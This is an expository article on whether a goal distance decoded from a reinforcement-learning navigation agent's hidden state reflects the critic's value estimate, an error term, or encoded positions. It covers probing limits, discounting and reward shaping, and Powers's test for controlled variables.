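# Does a decoded distance to the goal only reflect an agent's value estimate?

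## What a decoded distance to the goal could mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by rewarding it for what it does. In navigation, a standard test problem, the agent starts somewhere in a maze and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. Once the agent has learned the task, researchers can record the activity inside its neural network and try to work out from that activity alone how far the agent is from the goal. They often succeed, and there is more than one possible explanation. The agent may steer by comparing its location with the goal's, in which case the distance is part of how it steers. But training also teaches many such agents to predict how much reward is still to come, and that prediction usually changes steadily with distance, whether or not the agent uses distance to steer.

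### An agent in a grid maze

As an example, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with the goal in the top right corner. At each step, its *state* is the square it occupies, and it picks one of four *actions*: up, down, left or right. Moving onto the goal square gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0. The agent picks actions according to its *policy*, which is normally a set of probabilities for each state, such as 0.7 for right and 0.1 for each of the other three moves.

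With this reward alone, the agent has no reason to hurry, because it earns 1 whether its route takes eight moves or eighty. Designers commonly fix this with a *discount factor* or a *step penalty*. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A step penalty is a small negative reward at every step until the agent reaches the goal.

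The *value* of a state is the total future reward expected from it, with later rewards counted for less if there is discounting:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ is the reward for the move after that, and E is the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows its current policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent always takes a shortest route. The squares next to the goal then have a value of 1, squares two moves away 0.9, squares three moves away 0.81, and the opposite corner, eight moves away, about 0.48. With a step penalty of 0.01 and no discounting, the squares next to the goal have a value of 0.99 and the opposite corner 0.92. In both cases value falls with distance, and the discount factor or the penalty determines the shape of the curve. Value also depends on the policy, so an agent that still takes detours has lower values in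 the same squares.

Distance here means *path distance*, the length of the shortest route the agent can take. Adding a wall between two neighbouring squares increases their path distance from one move to three but doesn't change their *straight-line distance*, which ignores walls.

### The actor and the critic

Many navigation agents learn by an actor-critic method. The *actor* is the part of the agent that chooses actions, so it is another name for the policy. The *critic* is the part that training shapes to estimate value. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out a widely used version, and its training loop is simple in outline. The agent acts for a while under its current policy. For each state it passed through, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that followed, and where the recording stops before the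 episode does, the critic's own estimate stands in for the rest. The critic's estimate for that state then moves towards this total. The actor changes in proportion to

(R − V(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

where R is the total, V(s) is the critic's estimate and the last term is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more probable.

For example, when the agent is three moves from the goal, the critic's estimate is 0.7 because the agent still wanders. The update compares what the agent collects on each attempt with this estimate. If the agent goes straight to the goal, it collects 0.81, which is 0.11 above the estimate, so its first move becomes more probable. If it steps away first and needs five moves in all, it collects 0.66, which is 0.04 below the estimate, so that first move becomes less probable.

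The textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* shows that subtracting the critic's estimate leaves the average update unchanged, because the estimate is the same for every action in a state and the action probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting it can make the updates less noisy, which speeds up learning.

An actor and a critic can share most of a network. In the agents that Mnih and colleagues trained, one set of layers processes the input and feeds two output layers. One output layer produces action probabilities, and the other, the *value head*, produces a single number, the value estimate. Both take as input the *hidden state*, the network's internal activity at one moment. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used the same layout for agents that find goals in three-dimensional mazes from camera-like images. The hidden state in these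 agents is a list of 256 numbers, and the policy and the value estimate are separate linear functions of it.

When the actor and critic share layers, the critic's training signal passes back through them and pushes the hidden state to carry whatever the value head needs, so a distance decoded from that state could come from the critic's training. The actor and critic can also be separate networks. *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, uses a critic that is a second full-size copy of the actor's network with a value head on top. With separate networks, the critic's loss does not contribute directly to the actor's updates, and the critic influences the actor only through the baseline, as *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026) explains for an application in particle physics. A distance decoded from the actor's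 network would then be harder to attribute to the critic.

### What a probe measures

A *probe* is a simple model, usually a linear regression, that a researcher fits to predict some quantity from the hidden state. For distance in the maze the procedure runs as follows. The researcher lets the finished agent move around for several thousand steps and stores, for each step, the hidden state h and the true distance d. The network's own weights stay fixed. The probe predicts

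d̂ = w·h + b

with one weight for each number in the hidden state and a constant b, and the fitting chooses w and b to make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The researcher then scores the probe on steps that played no part in the fitting. A usual score is R², the share of the variation in distance that the predictions account for: 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than naming the average distance every time. For categories the score is accuracy. Mirowski and colleagues fitted a linear classifier that named the agent's square among 50 in their small mazes and 135 in their large ones, and they stopped the classifier's training signal from flowing back into the agent, so that it could read the representation without changing it.

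A good score shows that a weighted sum can extract information about distance from the hidden state. It does not show that the agent uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says this is because researchers train the probe on the activity of an already trained network, and the original task plays no part in the probe's score. The maze probe would therefore score exactly as well on the same recordings if something else had chosen the agent's moves.

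A network may well encode information that it doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments on language models in which he, Ravichander and Hovy made a property useless for the training task by giving it the same value in every training example. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. It lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support. It also warns that a low score may only mean that the probe was too simple.

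A navigation agent's hidden state could contain a perfectly decodable distance to the goal that has no effect on the agent's current action. In Mirowski and colleagues' agents, the policy output computes scores for eight actions as weighted sums of 256 numbers. The hidden state can therefore change in at least 248 independent directions without altering the action probabilities at that step, and the distance could lie along one of them. Such a change might still affect a later move, because these agents have memory. Similarly, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes recover information from language models' hidden states that their next-word predictions don't contain.

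Position can be easier to decode from the network of a maze agent that navigates worse. In an I-shaped maze whose opposite arms look nearly alike, the classifier found the right location 87.8% of the time for an agent that averaged 203 points per episode, and 68.5% of the time for one that averaged 252. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the better agent had learned a symmetric policy that did not need its exact position. The two agents differ in other ways, and accuracy and score seemed to go together in most of the mazes, so this case is only weak evidence of what either network uses.

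### Three readings of the same number

The idea that an agent steers by distance comes from control engineering, where the standard example is a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a 17-degree room acts on a difference of 3 degrees, running the heating until the difference is zero. This is the *error term*, the difference between the current state and the target state that a controller acts to reduce. If a thermometer hangs on the same wall, subtracting its reading from 20 also gives 3, and the result also shrinks as the room warms, but removing the thermometer doesn't affect the heating.

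Suppose the maze agent is in the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom, six moves from the goal, and a probe fitted to its hidden state outputs 6.

On the *value reading*, the decoded 6 is the critic's value estimate in another form. If γ is 0.9, a well-trained critic puts the value of this square at about 0.59. The value head can only produce that number if the hidden state contains it or something very close to it, and a probe fitted to distance can read the same activity and rescale it to a distance. Mirowski and colleagues plotted value estimates from real agents, and these rise as the agent approaches the goal, as this reading requires.

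On the *error reading*, the 6 is the error term of the controller that picks the actions. The network separately represents where the agent is and where it should end up, and compares the two. The policy chooses moves that shrink the difference, and the probe has found the size of that difference.

On the *location reading*, which is the most modest, distance is decodable only because the hidden state encodes the positions of the agent and the goal. The network need not compute a distance, because the probe does. In an open grid with the goal in the top right corner, the number of moves left is (5 − column) + (5 − row), or 10 − column − row. A linear probe can learn this formula because it is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the goal never moves, the hidden state doesn't have to encode the goal's position, because fitting the probe builds it into the constant. If the goal changes from episode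 to episode, the probe needs both positions, in a richer form than plain coordinates. Neuroscientists call the general problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that this would not mean the retina recognises objects.

More than one of these readings can be true of the same agent. A network might encode the two positions in an early layer, compare them in a later one and estimate value from the result, so that probes on different layers would find distance for different reasons. Showing that the network encodes positions therefore does not rule out the other two readings. The value and error readings can also both be true of a single signal. If the hidden state shared by the actor and critic carries a value estimate, and the actor has learned to choose moves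 by it, then the decoded distance is both the critic's estimate and something the agent acts to change. Showing that the decoded distance tracks value therefore does not rule out the error reading.

### Why the choice matters

An error term would be evidence about what the agent is steering towards. Suppose the goal was in the top right corner throughout training and someone now moves it. An agent that learned to go to the corner and one that learned to go to the goal square would have behaved identically during training. An error term depends on the wanted state, so a researcher who could find the term and the state where it falls to zero might tell the two agents apart before either moves. The peak of a value estimate only shows where the critic predicts reward, and the actor may have learned something else.

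The difference between predicting value and acting is especially clear in a standard actor-critic agent, because an engineer can remove its value head after training without changing its actions. At each step the hidden state goes to both output layers. The policy layer produces the probabilities from which the agent samples its action, and the value head produces a number that only the training algorithm uses. *Policy Gradient Methods* describes policies of this kind as ones that "can select actions without consulting a value function". If the policy and value function are separate networks, the engineer can delete the whole critic.

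Removing the value head does not remove any information about value that critic training may have put in a shared hidden state, and the actor can still use that information. Some agents also choose actions by their value estimates, so removing the critic would leave them with no way to act. Older action-value methods estimate a value for every available action and use those estimates to choose one, while *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) drops the separate actor and generates actions from the critic's gradient.

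A high score on a standard probe shows that the distance to the goal can be decoded from an agent's hidden state, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses that distance to choose its moves. The distance may be decodable only because the network predicts reward or keeps track of positions.

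## How discounting and step penalties tie value to distance

When an agent always takes a shortest route, a short formula gives the value of each square from its path distance to the goal, the reward, the step penalty and the discount factor. An accurate critic's value estimates for such an agent therefore encode distance. Real agents and reward schemes differ from this ideal in ways that can weaken, remove or reverse the relationship between value and distance.

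### The value of a square d moves from the goal

Suppose the agent is d moves from the goal. It earns a reward R on arrival and pays a step penalty c on every move, including the last. Its first d − 1 moves each bring −c, and the last brings R − c. After d − 1 steps of discounting, the arrival reward contributes γ^(d−1)·R. The penalties add up to c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1)), which is a geometric series equal to c(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). The value is therefore

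V(d) = γ^(d−1)·R − c·(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, the penalties simply add up to c·d, and the formula becomes

V(d) = R − c·d

The table gives some values for an arrival reward of 1.

| Moves to the goal | γ = 0.9, no penalty | γ = 0.99, no penalty | γ = 1, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Published versions differ slightly. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) uses an arrival reward of 1 and no step penalty, and counts one more step of delay, so the value is γ^d. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent on a line with a penalty of 1 per step and no arrival reward. Its value is −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), which is the formula above with R = 0 and c = 1.

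Anyone who knows γ, R and c can also run the formula backwards. With discounting and no penalty,

d = 1 + ln(V/R)/ln γ

so a value of 0.6561 at γ = 0.9 gives a distance of 5. With a penalty and no discounting, d = (R − V)/c. With both, write K for c/(1 − γ), and then

d = ln[(V + K)/(R/γ + K)]/ln γ

A perfectly accurate critic therefore fixes the exact distance in every column of the table.

### How well a straight line recovers distance

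A linear probe can't compute the logarithm needed to recover distance from a discounted value. If the hidden state carried information about distance only through the value estimate, the probe could do no better than a linear fit of distance to value. That fit is exact for an agent with a step penalty and no discounting, but with discounting its accuracy depends on γ. For distances spread evenly from 1 to 50 moves, R² is 0.996 at γ = 0.99, with a typical error of about 0.9 moves. At γ = 0.9, R² falls to 0.72 and the typical error rises to about 7.7 moves.

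At γ = 0.9, the best line is d̂ = 35.0 − 47.7·V. It predicts a distance of −13 moves for a square next to the goal and 35 for a square 50 moves away. It can never predict more than 35, because value never falls below zero.

The size of the maze matters as much as the discount factor. Discounting cuts a reward to a little over a third of its value after about 1/(1 − γ) moves, which is 10 moves at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Over distances much shorter than this, value falls almost linearly with distance. If the maze with γ = 0.9 had distances of only 1 to 10 moves, R² would rise from 0.72 to 0.98.

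Adding a step penalty to a discounted agent only stretches and shifts its exponential value curve, because the general formula can be written as V(d) = (R/γ + K)·γ^d − K. The curve gets no straighter, and R² doesn't change.

Strong discounting also makes distant squares hard to tell apart. With no step penalty, one extra move lowers the value by γ^(d−1)·(1 − γ)·R. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.1 next to the goal but only about 0.0006 at 50 moves. If the critic overestimates the value by 0.01, the inverted formula is off by 0.14 moves for a square 5 moves away, but it places a square 50 moves away at 40. If the critic underestimates the value by 0.01, the far square gets a negative value and the formula gives no distance. At γ = 0.99, the same error shifts a square 50 moves away by only 1.6 moves.

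Training does little to correct the critic's errors in these far values. It penalises the squared error, and at γ = 0.9 a square 40 moves away has a value of 0.016 and one 50 moves away has a value of 0.006, so confusing the two adds almost nothing to the penalty. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar effect in Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. Discounting there gives less weight to errors where values are low.

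A probe on a real agent with γ = 0.9 could score above 0.72, because the rest of the hidden state may contain positions, or quantities that the network computes on the way to its value estimate. Such a score would show that the probe used more than the final value estimate, but the extra information could still have come from critic training.

### What loosens the tie

Few agents take a shortest route from every square, and their detours affect the value. With a single reward of 1 on arrival, the value is the average of γ^(T−1), where T is the number of moves the agent takes to reach the goal. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 starts three moves from the goal, goes straight there half the time and takes seven moves the other half. The value is 0.67, which the inverted formula converts to 4.8 moves, much closer to the agent's average of 5 than to the shortest route of 3. The result is slightly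 below the average because γ^T flattens at large T, so long routes lower the value less than short routes raise it. With a step penalty and no discounting, the converted distance would be exactly 5.

If detours lengthened every route by a fifth, value would still be a function of distance, and a probe would work about as well as it would without detours. Uneven detours weaken the relationship because two squares at the same distance then have different values. This unevenness can build up over long routes. Jeon and Lee prove that if a recorded route passes through an intermediate point, its excess over the shortest path is at least the sum of its two parts' excesses.

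Some training methods aim to learn the length of the routes the agent actually takes. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to distinguish states that followed the current one from states drawn at random. They show that, up to a scaling factor, this critic learns the discounted probability of being at the goal later under the policies that collected the data. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these contrastive methods recover the distance for the policy that collected the data rather than the shortest distance.

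Random movement has similar effects. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, ran experiments in a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Every step costs 1 and there is no discounting. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on that work, explains that an attempted move makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so the value is roughly −d/0.8. A square eight moves away is worth about −10. With discounting, and in a maze where a failed move leaves the agent where it is, each square of distance multiplies the value by

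pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ)

where p is the chance that a move succeeds. For p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 this is 0.878, so the noise acts like slightly stronger discounting. Noise that is the same everywhere only changes the scale. A slippery patch in one corridor lowers the values behind it and leaves other squares at the same distance unaffected.

A chance of failure can tie value to distance even without discounting or a step penalty. If every move carries a 2% risk of ending the episode without reward, the agent's value is 0.98^d. If the risk is concentrated in one place, squares at the same distance can have different values. Suppose two squares are both five moves from the goal, but the route from one of them crosses a pit that ends 30% of attempts. At γ = 0.9 their values are 0.66 and 0.46, and inverting the formula gives a distance of 8.4 moves for the second square. The best policy would avoid the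 pit if there were a safe route two moves longer, since two extra moves reduce the value by 19% and the pit reduces it by 30%.

When there are several goals, the agent's value depends on which one it should choose. Suppose it can earn 1 at a goal two moves away or 3 at a goal ten moves away, and the episode ends at either. At γ = 0.9 the two are worth 0.90 and 1.16, so the agent should head for the farther goal, and its value then depends on the distance to that goal. Even with one goal, the same value would correspond to different distances if the size of the reward changed from episode to episode. Doubling the reward raises the value as much as moving the agent 6.6 moves closer at γ = 0.9, or 69 moves closer at γ = 0.99.

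Under a time limit, a square's value also depends on how many moves are left. If ten moves are left and the only reward comes on arrival, a square 12 moves from the goal is worth nothing, while a square 8 moves away keeps its usual value of 0.48 at γ = 0.9. If the network has no information about the time, the critic can only learn each square's average value over the different amounts of time left.

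In some tasks the agent starts again from a random square each time it reaches the goal. The value then includes later successes as well:

V(d) = γ^(d−1)·(R + γ·V̄)

Here V̄ is the average value of the squares where the agent may restart, and there is no step penalty. If those squares are spread evenly over distances of 1 to 50, the factor in brackets is 1.22 at γ = 0.9 and 4.59 at γ = 0.99. The factor is the same for every square, so the shape of the curve doesn't change and a probe would do equally well. If the task also has a time limit, the factor varies, because an agent late in the episode has fewer successes left to collect.

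### Rewards that flatten or reverse the slope

If there is no discounting or step penalty and the agent always succeeds, the formula reduces to V(d) = R. Every square then has the same value, so an accurate value estimate contains no information about distance. The condition that the agent always succeeds is hard to meet, though. For example, a limit on episode length can make the agent fail more often when it starts far from the goal, which lowers the value of distant squares.

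Value can also rise with distance. Designers often pay a navigation agent for progress, because a reward at the goal alone gives it little to learn from early in training. Suppose each move towards the goal earns p and each move away costs p. An agent on a shortest route collects p − c on every move, so

V(d) = γ^(d−1)·R + (p − c)·(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, value is R + (p − c)·d. If p is smaller than c, value falls with distance. If they are equal, value doesn't change with distance, and if p is larger, value rises because a more distant agent has more progress rewards still to collect. With discounting, value rises with distance when γ(p − c) is greater than (1 − γ)·R.

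The reward in Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, is of this kind. Their agents move through simulated houses towards a point given by its coordinates, a task known as point-goal navigation. They cannot see and sense only their own movement. An agent earns 2.5 for stopping within 0.2 metres of the goal. On every other step it earns the number of metres by which its path distance has fallen, minus 0.001, and γ is 0.99. A forward move covers 0.25 metres, so if it leads straight along the shortest path it earns 0.249. An agent that needs n such moves and no turns, followed by a stop, has a value of

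24.9 − 22.4·0.99^n

This value is 3.4 at one metre from the goal, 9.9 at ten metres and 18.2 at thirty, the longest distance tested. It rises steeply because a forward move earns 0.249, while one more step of delay reduces the final bonus by only 0.025.

The blind agents take much longer routes than necessary, with an average path efficiency of about 63%. This delays their rewards but doesn't change the total progress reward, because each metre of retreat subtracts as much as a metre of advance adds. The total equals the starting distance minus the distance left when the agent stops.

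Reversing the slope doesn't change a probe's score, because the fit can give value a positive weight as easily as a negative one. For distances spread evenly from 0 to 30 metres, a straight line through the values above has an R² of 0.98. Value and distance are still closely related in such an agent, but a high value no longer means the goal is near.

The penalty for moving away from the goal is essential. Klassen cites a 1998 project in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it could collect reward on one side of the circle and lose none on the other.

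Ng and colleagues worked out how a designer can add such rewards safely. The designer picks a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, for each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Over an episode, the potentials of the states between the first and last cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once with the same discount. If the potential is zero at the goal, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) for the starting state s, whatever route the agent takes. The new optimal value is therefore V*(s) − Φ(s), where V* is the optimal value in the original task. The value of each action in a state falls by the same Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. Klassen points out that the value under every other policy also falls by Φ(s).

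If the designer chooses Φ = V*, the optimal policy stays the same, but the new optimal value, and so the correct value estimate, is zero in every square. In the earlier maze with γ = 0.9, V* is 0.81 three moves from the goal and 0.9 two moves away. Moving from three moves away to two earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, which is 0. The last move earns the arrival reward of 1 minus a potential of 1, which is also 0. Moving from three moves away to four earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.15. The agent thus earns nothing on a shortest route and loses reward whenever it leaves one.

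An accurate critic also gives the actor the same learning signal in both tasks, because shaping lowers both the collected total and the critic's estimate by Φ(s), leaving their difference unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a related result for learners that store a separate value for each action in each state. One learner receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its stored values. After the same experience, both choose their next action with the same probabilities, provided that these depend only on the differences between action values. Their stored values still differ by Φ(s) throughout. The proof does not cover neural networks. If an actor and critic share layers, a different target for the critic could change the hidden state and therefore how the agent learns.

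Reward shaping can easily flatten part of the slope of value against distance. Ng and colleagues tried −d/0.8 as a potential in their noisy grid, and also half of it. The full potential roughly cancels the optimal value, and the half potential leaves about half the slope. A progress reward without discounting is the same kind of shaping, with a potential of −p·d. In point-goal navigation, this potential is so large compared with the step penalty that the slope reverses, and value increases with distance from the goal. With discounting, the plain difference in distance isn't exactly a potential-based reward, because the distance after the move should be multiplied by γ. Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, include that factor when they shape rewards with a learned distance.

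To make value completely flat, a designer has to know V* in advance. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) call this circular in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, since V* is part of what the agent is supposed to learn. In a small maze, though, a researcher can compute V* exactly beforehand. Adamczyk and colleagues instead use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as a potential that changes during training. The learned value settles at V*/(1 + η). At γ = 0.9, their convergence proof covers values of η only up to about 0.05, so within that range the method shrinks the value by at most 5% and can't flatten it.

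The potential can be any bounded function of the state, so a designer could make value follow the agent's column number or vary without any pattern. Agents with different potentials would still have the same optimal policies and path distances, which makes them useful for testing whether a decoded distance only reflects the value estimate.

### Value as a distance on purpose

Some researchers train value functions in order to get distances. They usually train an agent that can pursue many goals, using a *goal-conditioned* value, V(s, g), which depends on both the present state s and the goal g. An early example is *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which introduced an algorithm for goals that change from one task to the next. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) follows it in giving a reward of −1 at every step without discounting, so the value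 is exactly minus the path distance. The method builds a graph of the agent's stored observations, labels the connections with the learned distances and searches for a short route. The agent then travels from one intermediate point to the next. With this method it reached goals more than 100 steps away that the same policy could not reliably reach on its own.

Their method needs accurate distances, but the reward of −1 per step makes these hard to learn because a goal that the agent can't reach has a value of minus infinity. Their critic therefore predicts probabilities for a limited set of distances, with one final category for everything beyond the largest. They also average over several critics or use the most pessimistic one, because a single pair of distant places wrongly estimated to be close would act as a "wormhole" in the search.

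Goal-conditioned values have a structure that values for a single goal lack. The shortest route from a state s to a goal g can't be longer than the shortest route from s to some state w plus the shortest route from w to g. *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used this triangle inequality as a constraint on learned values, and *Transitive RL* (2025) uses it to build the value of a long route from the values of shorter ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, when every step carries a penalty and the agent has to reach the goal with the smallest total penalty, the negative of the optimal value is always a *quasimetric*. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions, as it would across a one-way door. The value of an imperfect policy may break the inequality. Wang and colleagues also note that, for a single fixed goal, the optimal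 value can be any function of the state.

Wang and colleagues' training method, quasimetric reinforcement learning, pushes all pairs of states as far apart as it can while never letting the distance covered by one step exceed that step's penalty. They compare this to pulling on two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can go. They tested the method on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, where some journeys carry a much smaller total penalty in one direction than in the other. Of the methods they compared, only theirs accurately recovered the distances both for a single goal and for many.

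In agents like these, a distance decoded from the critic is the value estimate by design. But this value doesn't indicate which way to go. Hyeon and colleagues illustrate this with the agent on a line. A goal one step to the left has the same value as a goal one step to the right, but reaching it takes the opposite move. An agent given only the distance to its goal could predict its future reward perfectly but couldn't choose a direction. They found a similar problem in the cube tasks of OGBench, a set of benchmark problems for goal-reaching agents. Policies given goals in a form learned for predicting value succeeded much less often than those given goals in a form learned for choosing actions, even though the value estimates rose reliably along the best routes.

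## What an error term must do, and where the predictions differ

A signal is an error term if it compares the current state with a goal state, drives the agent's actions and shrinks as a result of those actions. Decoding the signal with a probe doesn't test any of these conditions.

Control theory describes the conditions with a loop of equations. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, apply the loop to living things, which on their theory act to keep what they perceive close to levels that they set themselves. With all the conversion constants equal to 1, their equations become

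e = r − p

o = G·e

p = o + D

Here r is the wanted level, p is the perceived level and e is the error. The system's action has an effect o, everything else has an effect D, and the *gain* G is the strength of the response to an error. Combining the equations gives

e = (r − D)/(1 + G)

Suppose a room would be at 17 degrees without heating and the target is 20. With a gain of 30, the heater warms the room by 30 times the error, and the error settles at 3/31, or about 0.1 degrees. With a gain of 0, the system still computes the error but doesn't act on it, so the error stays at 3 degrees. A network that computed its distance to the goal but never used it to choose a move would be in the same position. If a fault made the heater cool the room by half the error, the error would grow to 6 degrees.

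### Powers's test for a controlled variable

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes a way to find out what a person or animal is controlling. The researcher picks a quantity that might be under control, disturbs it and checks whether the behaviour cancels the disturbance.

In his experiments, a practised participant used a stick to move a bar of light, the cursor, up and down a screen. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance to the cursor's position, which the participant could detect only by watching the cursor. When the task was to keep the cursor level with a row of dots, its position typically varied by about 2% of the full scale, and the stick movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. Participants did equally well when they chose another height for the cursor, so the target height was set by the participant rather than the equipment.

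In another experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other, and the participant chose one to hold steady. For each cursor, Powers calculated how much its position would vary if the stick and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it actually varied. His stability factor is zero when the two are equal and negative when the cursor varies less than expected. It was typically between −4 and −9 for a cursor under control, and for the others between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs.

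Powers then checked that participants needed to see the cursor they were controlling. Covering it with a strip of cardboard stopped them from controlling it, while covering the other cursors had no effect. He considers this check necessary because a system can control only what it senses.

Correlation with the stick's position would have identified the wrong cursor as the controlled one. The controlled cursor's correlation with the stick was usually below 0.1, while uncontrolled cursors' correlations reached 0.8. The strongest correlation, above 0.99, was between the stick and the disturbance, which participants couldn't see. This happens because good control removes most of the variation in the controlled quantity. A maze agent is a less extreme case, since it starts with a large error and the episode ends when the error reaches zero. Even so, the agent may be controlling a decoded distance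 that correlates only weakly with its moves, and a strong correlation may come from a by-product.

For the same reason, if the disturbance has its full effect on the quantity, Powers and colleagues count that as evidence against control. In their example, researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers. The beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker, which suggests that they act to keep that sound quiet.

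A researcher can run the test in a maze by pushing the agent off course. Suppose the agent starts six moves from the goal, and after three moves a push sends it back to the start. An agent replaying a memorised list of six moves will stop three squares short of the goal, while one controlling its distance to the goal will make three extra moves and reach it.

An agent can pass this test without computing a distance. Its policy could be a table of arrows, one for each square, that all lead towards a fixed goal. This agent recovers from every push, although nothing inside it represents the distance or compares two positions. The test identifies a quantity that the behaviour keeps under control, but a different signal may produce that behaviour. To show that a decoded distance produces the behaviour, a researcher has to disturb it inside the network and see whether the agent's moves change.

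A push also changes several quantities at once. It increases the path distance, usually increases the straight-line distance, and lowers the value, and all these changes reverse when the agent returns to its route. The researcher therefore needs disturbances that affect the candidates differently, as the separate disturbances did for Powers's four cursors. But the agent can't counteract some of these disturbances. If the reward halves, the value of every square halves, and an agent already on a shortest route can't undo the drop, so its failure to do so isn't evidence about whether it steers by value.

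An agent's route alone is weak evidence about its internal signal. Powers made a cursor three times as responsive to the control stick at the edges of the screen as in the centre. Participants adjusted their stick movements to match, mostly without noticing, and kept the cursor as steady as before. Their movements reflected the equipment more than the person. Similarly, a competent agent's route mostly reflects the layout of the maze, and agents with different internal signals can take the same route.

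Human observers also make this mistake. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, filmed a volunteer and a demonstrator who each held a pen in one end of a knotted pair of rubber bands. The volunteer was told to keep the knot over a dot on a whiteboard while the demonstrator moved the other pen. In the first study, none of the 102 viewers worked out this instruction. Across the studies, the most common guesses included drawing something and copying or mirroring the demonstrator.

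### Why distance alone cannot steer

An error signal in a control loop has a direction as well as a size. A temperature error of 3 degrees requires heating if the room is too cold and cooling if it is too hot. Distance has no sign, so it doesn't indicate the direction of the error.

In the previous section's example, an agent on a line is at position s and its goal is at position g. The distance |s − g| is 1 whether the goal is one step to the left or one step to the right, but s − g is 1 for the goal on the left and −1 for the goal on the right. Hyeon and colleagues point out that either quantity is enough for a perfect value estimate, but only s − g is enough for a perfect policy.

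They also compared different descriptions of the goal in a four-by-four grid, where the agent has to carry one of two cubes to a given square. The grid is small enough to compute the best action in every situation exactly. The policy received the current state and a compressed description of the goal, and it averaged the best actions over all the goals that fitted the description. When the description was only the optimal value, the policy often failed. Separate distances along each axis worked better, but the lack of directions still limited the policy. Policies that received only the directions tended to succeed, even without the distance to the goal.

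The argument applies only when the goal changes. If the goal is always in the top right corner, the agent's own square determines the best move. Distance is then redundant, and failing to find directional information would not be evidence against the agent having a goal.

Willett and colleagues built a computer model of the volunteer as a controller of the kind that the error reading describes. The model has two signed error terms, one for the horizontal gap between knot and dot and one for the vertical gap. Its pen movements accounted for 97% of the variation in the volunteer's. The distance from knot to dot can be calculated from the two gaps, but the model never calculates it.

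If a maze agent works in this way, the probe computes the decoded distance by combining several signed errors. For a goal two columns to the right and three rows up in an open grid, the errors are 2 and 3, and the probe returns 5. Researchers could test for the signed errors with probes, but success wouldn't favour the error reading over the location reading. Each signed error is one coordinate minus another, so a linear probe can compute it from two encoded positions.

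The wanted state may also differ from the goal the researcher has in mind. Willett and colleagues' model fitted best when its target for the knot was slightly to one side of the dot. The model then typically deviated from the volunteer's pen by about 3% of the range of movement, compared with 7% when the target was the dot itself. They attribute the offset to the angle from which the volunteer saw the board. An agent may likewise aim for a point beside the nominal goal, and its error would then reach zero at that point.

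### Steering by differences in value

An agent has to compare at least two values to tell which direction to go. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right and γ is 0.9. The agent's square has a value of 0.81, the square on its right 0.9 and the square on its left 0.73. If the agent can estimate both neighbours' values, it should go right. For that it needs either a model of where each action leads or a separate value for each action. It could instead remember the value before its last move, carry on if the value has risen and turn round if it has fallen.

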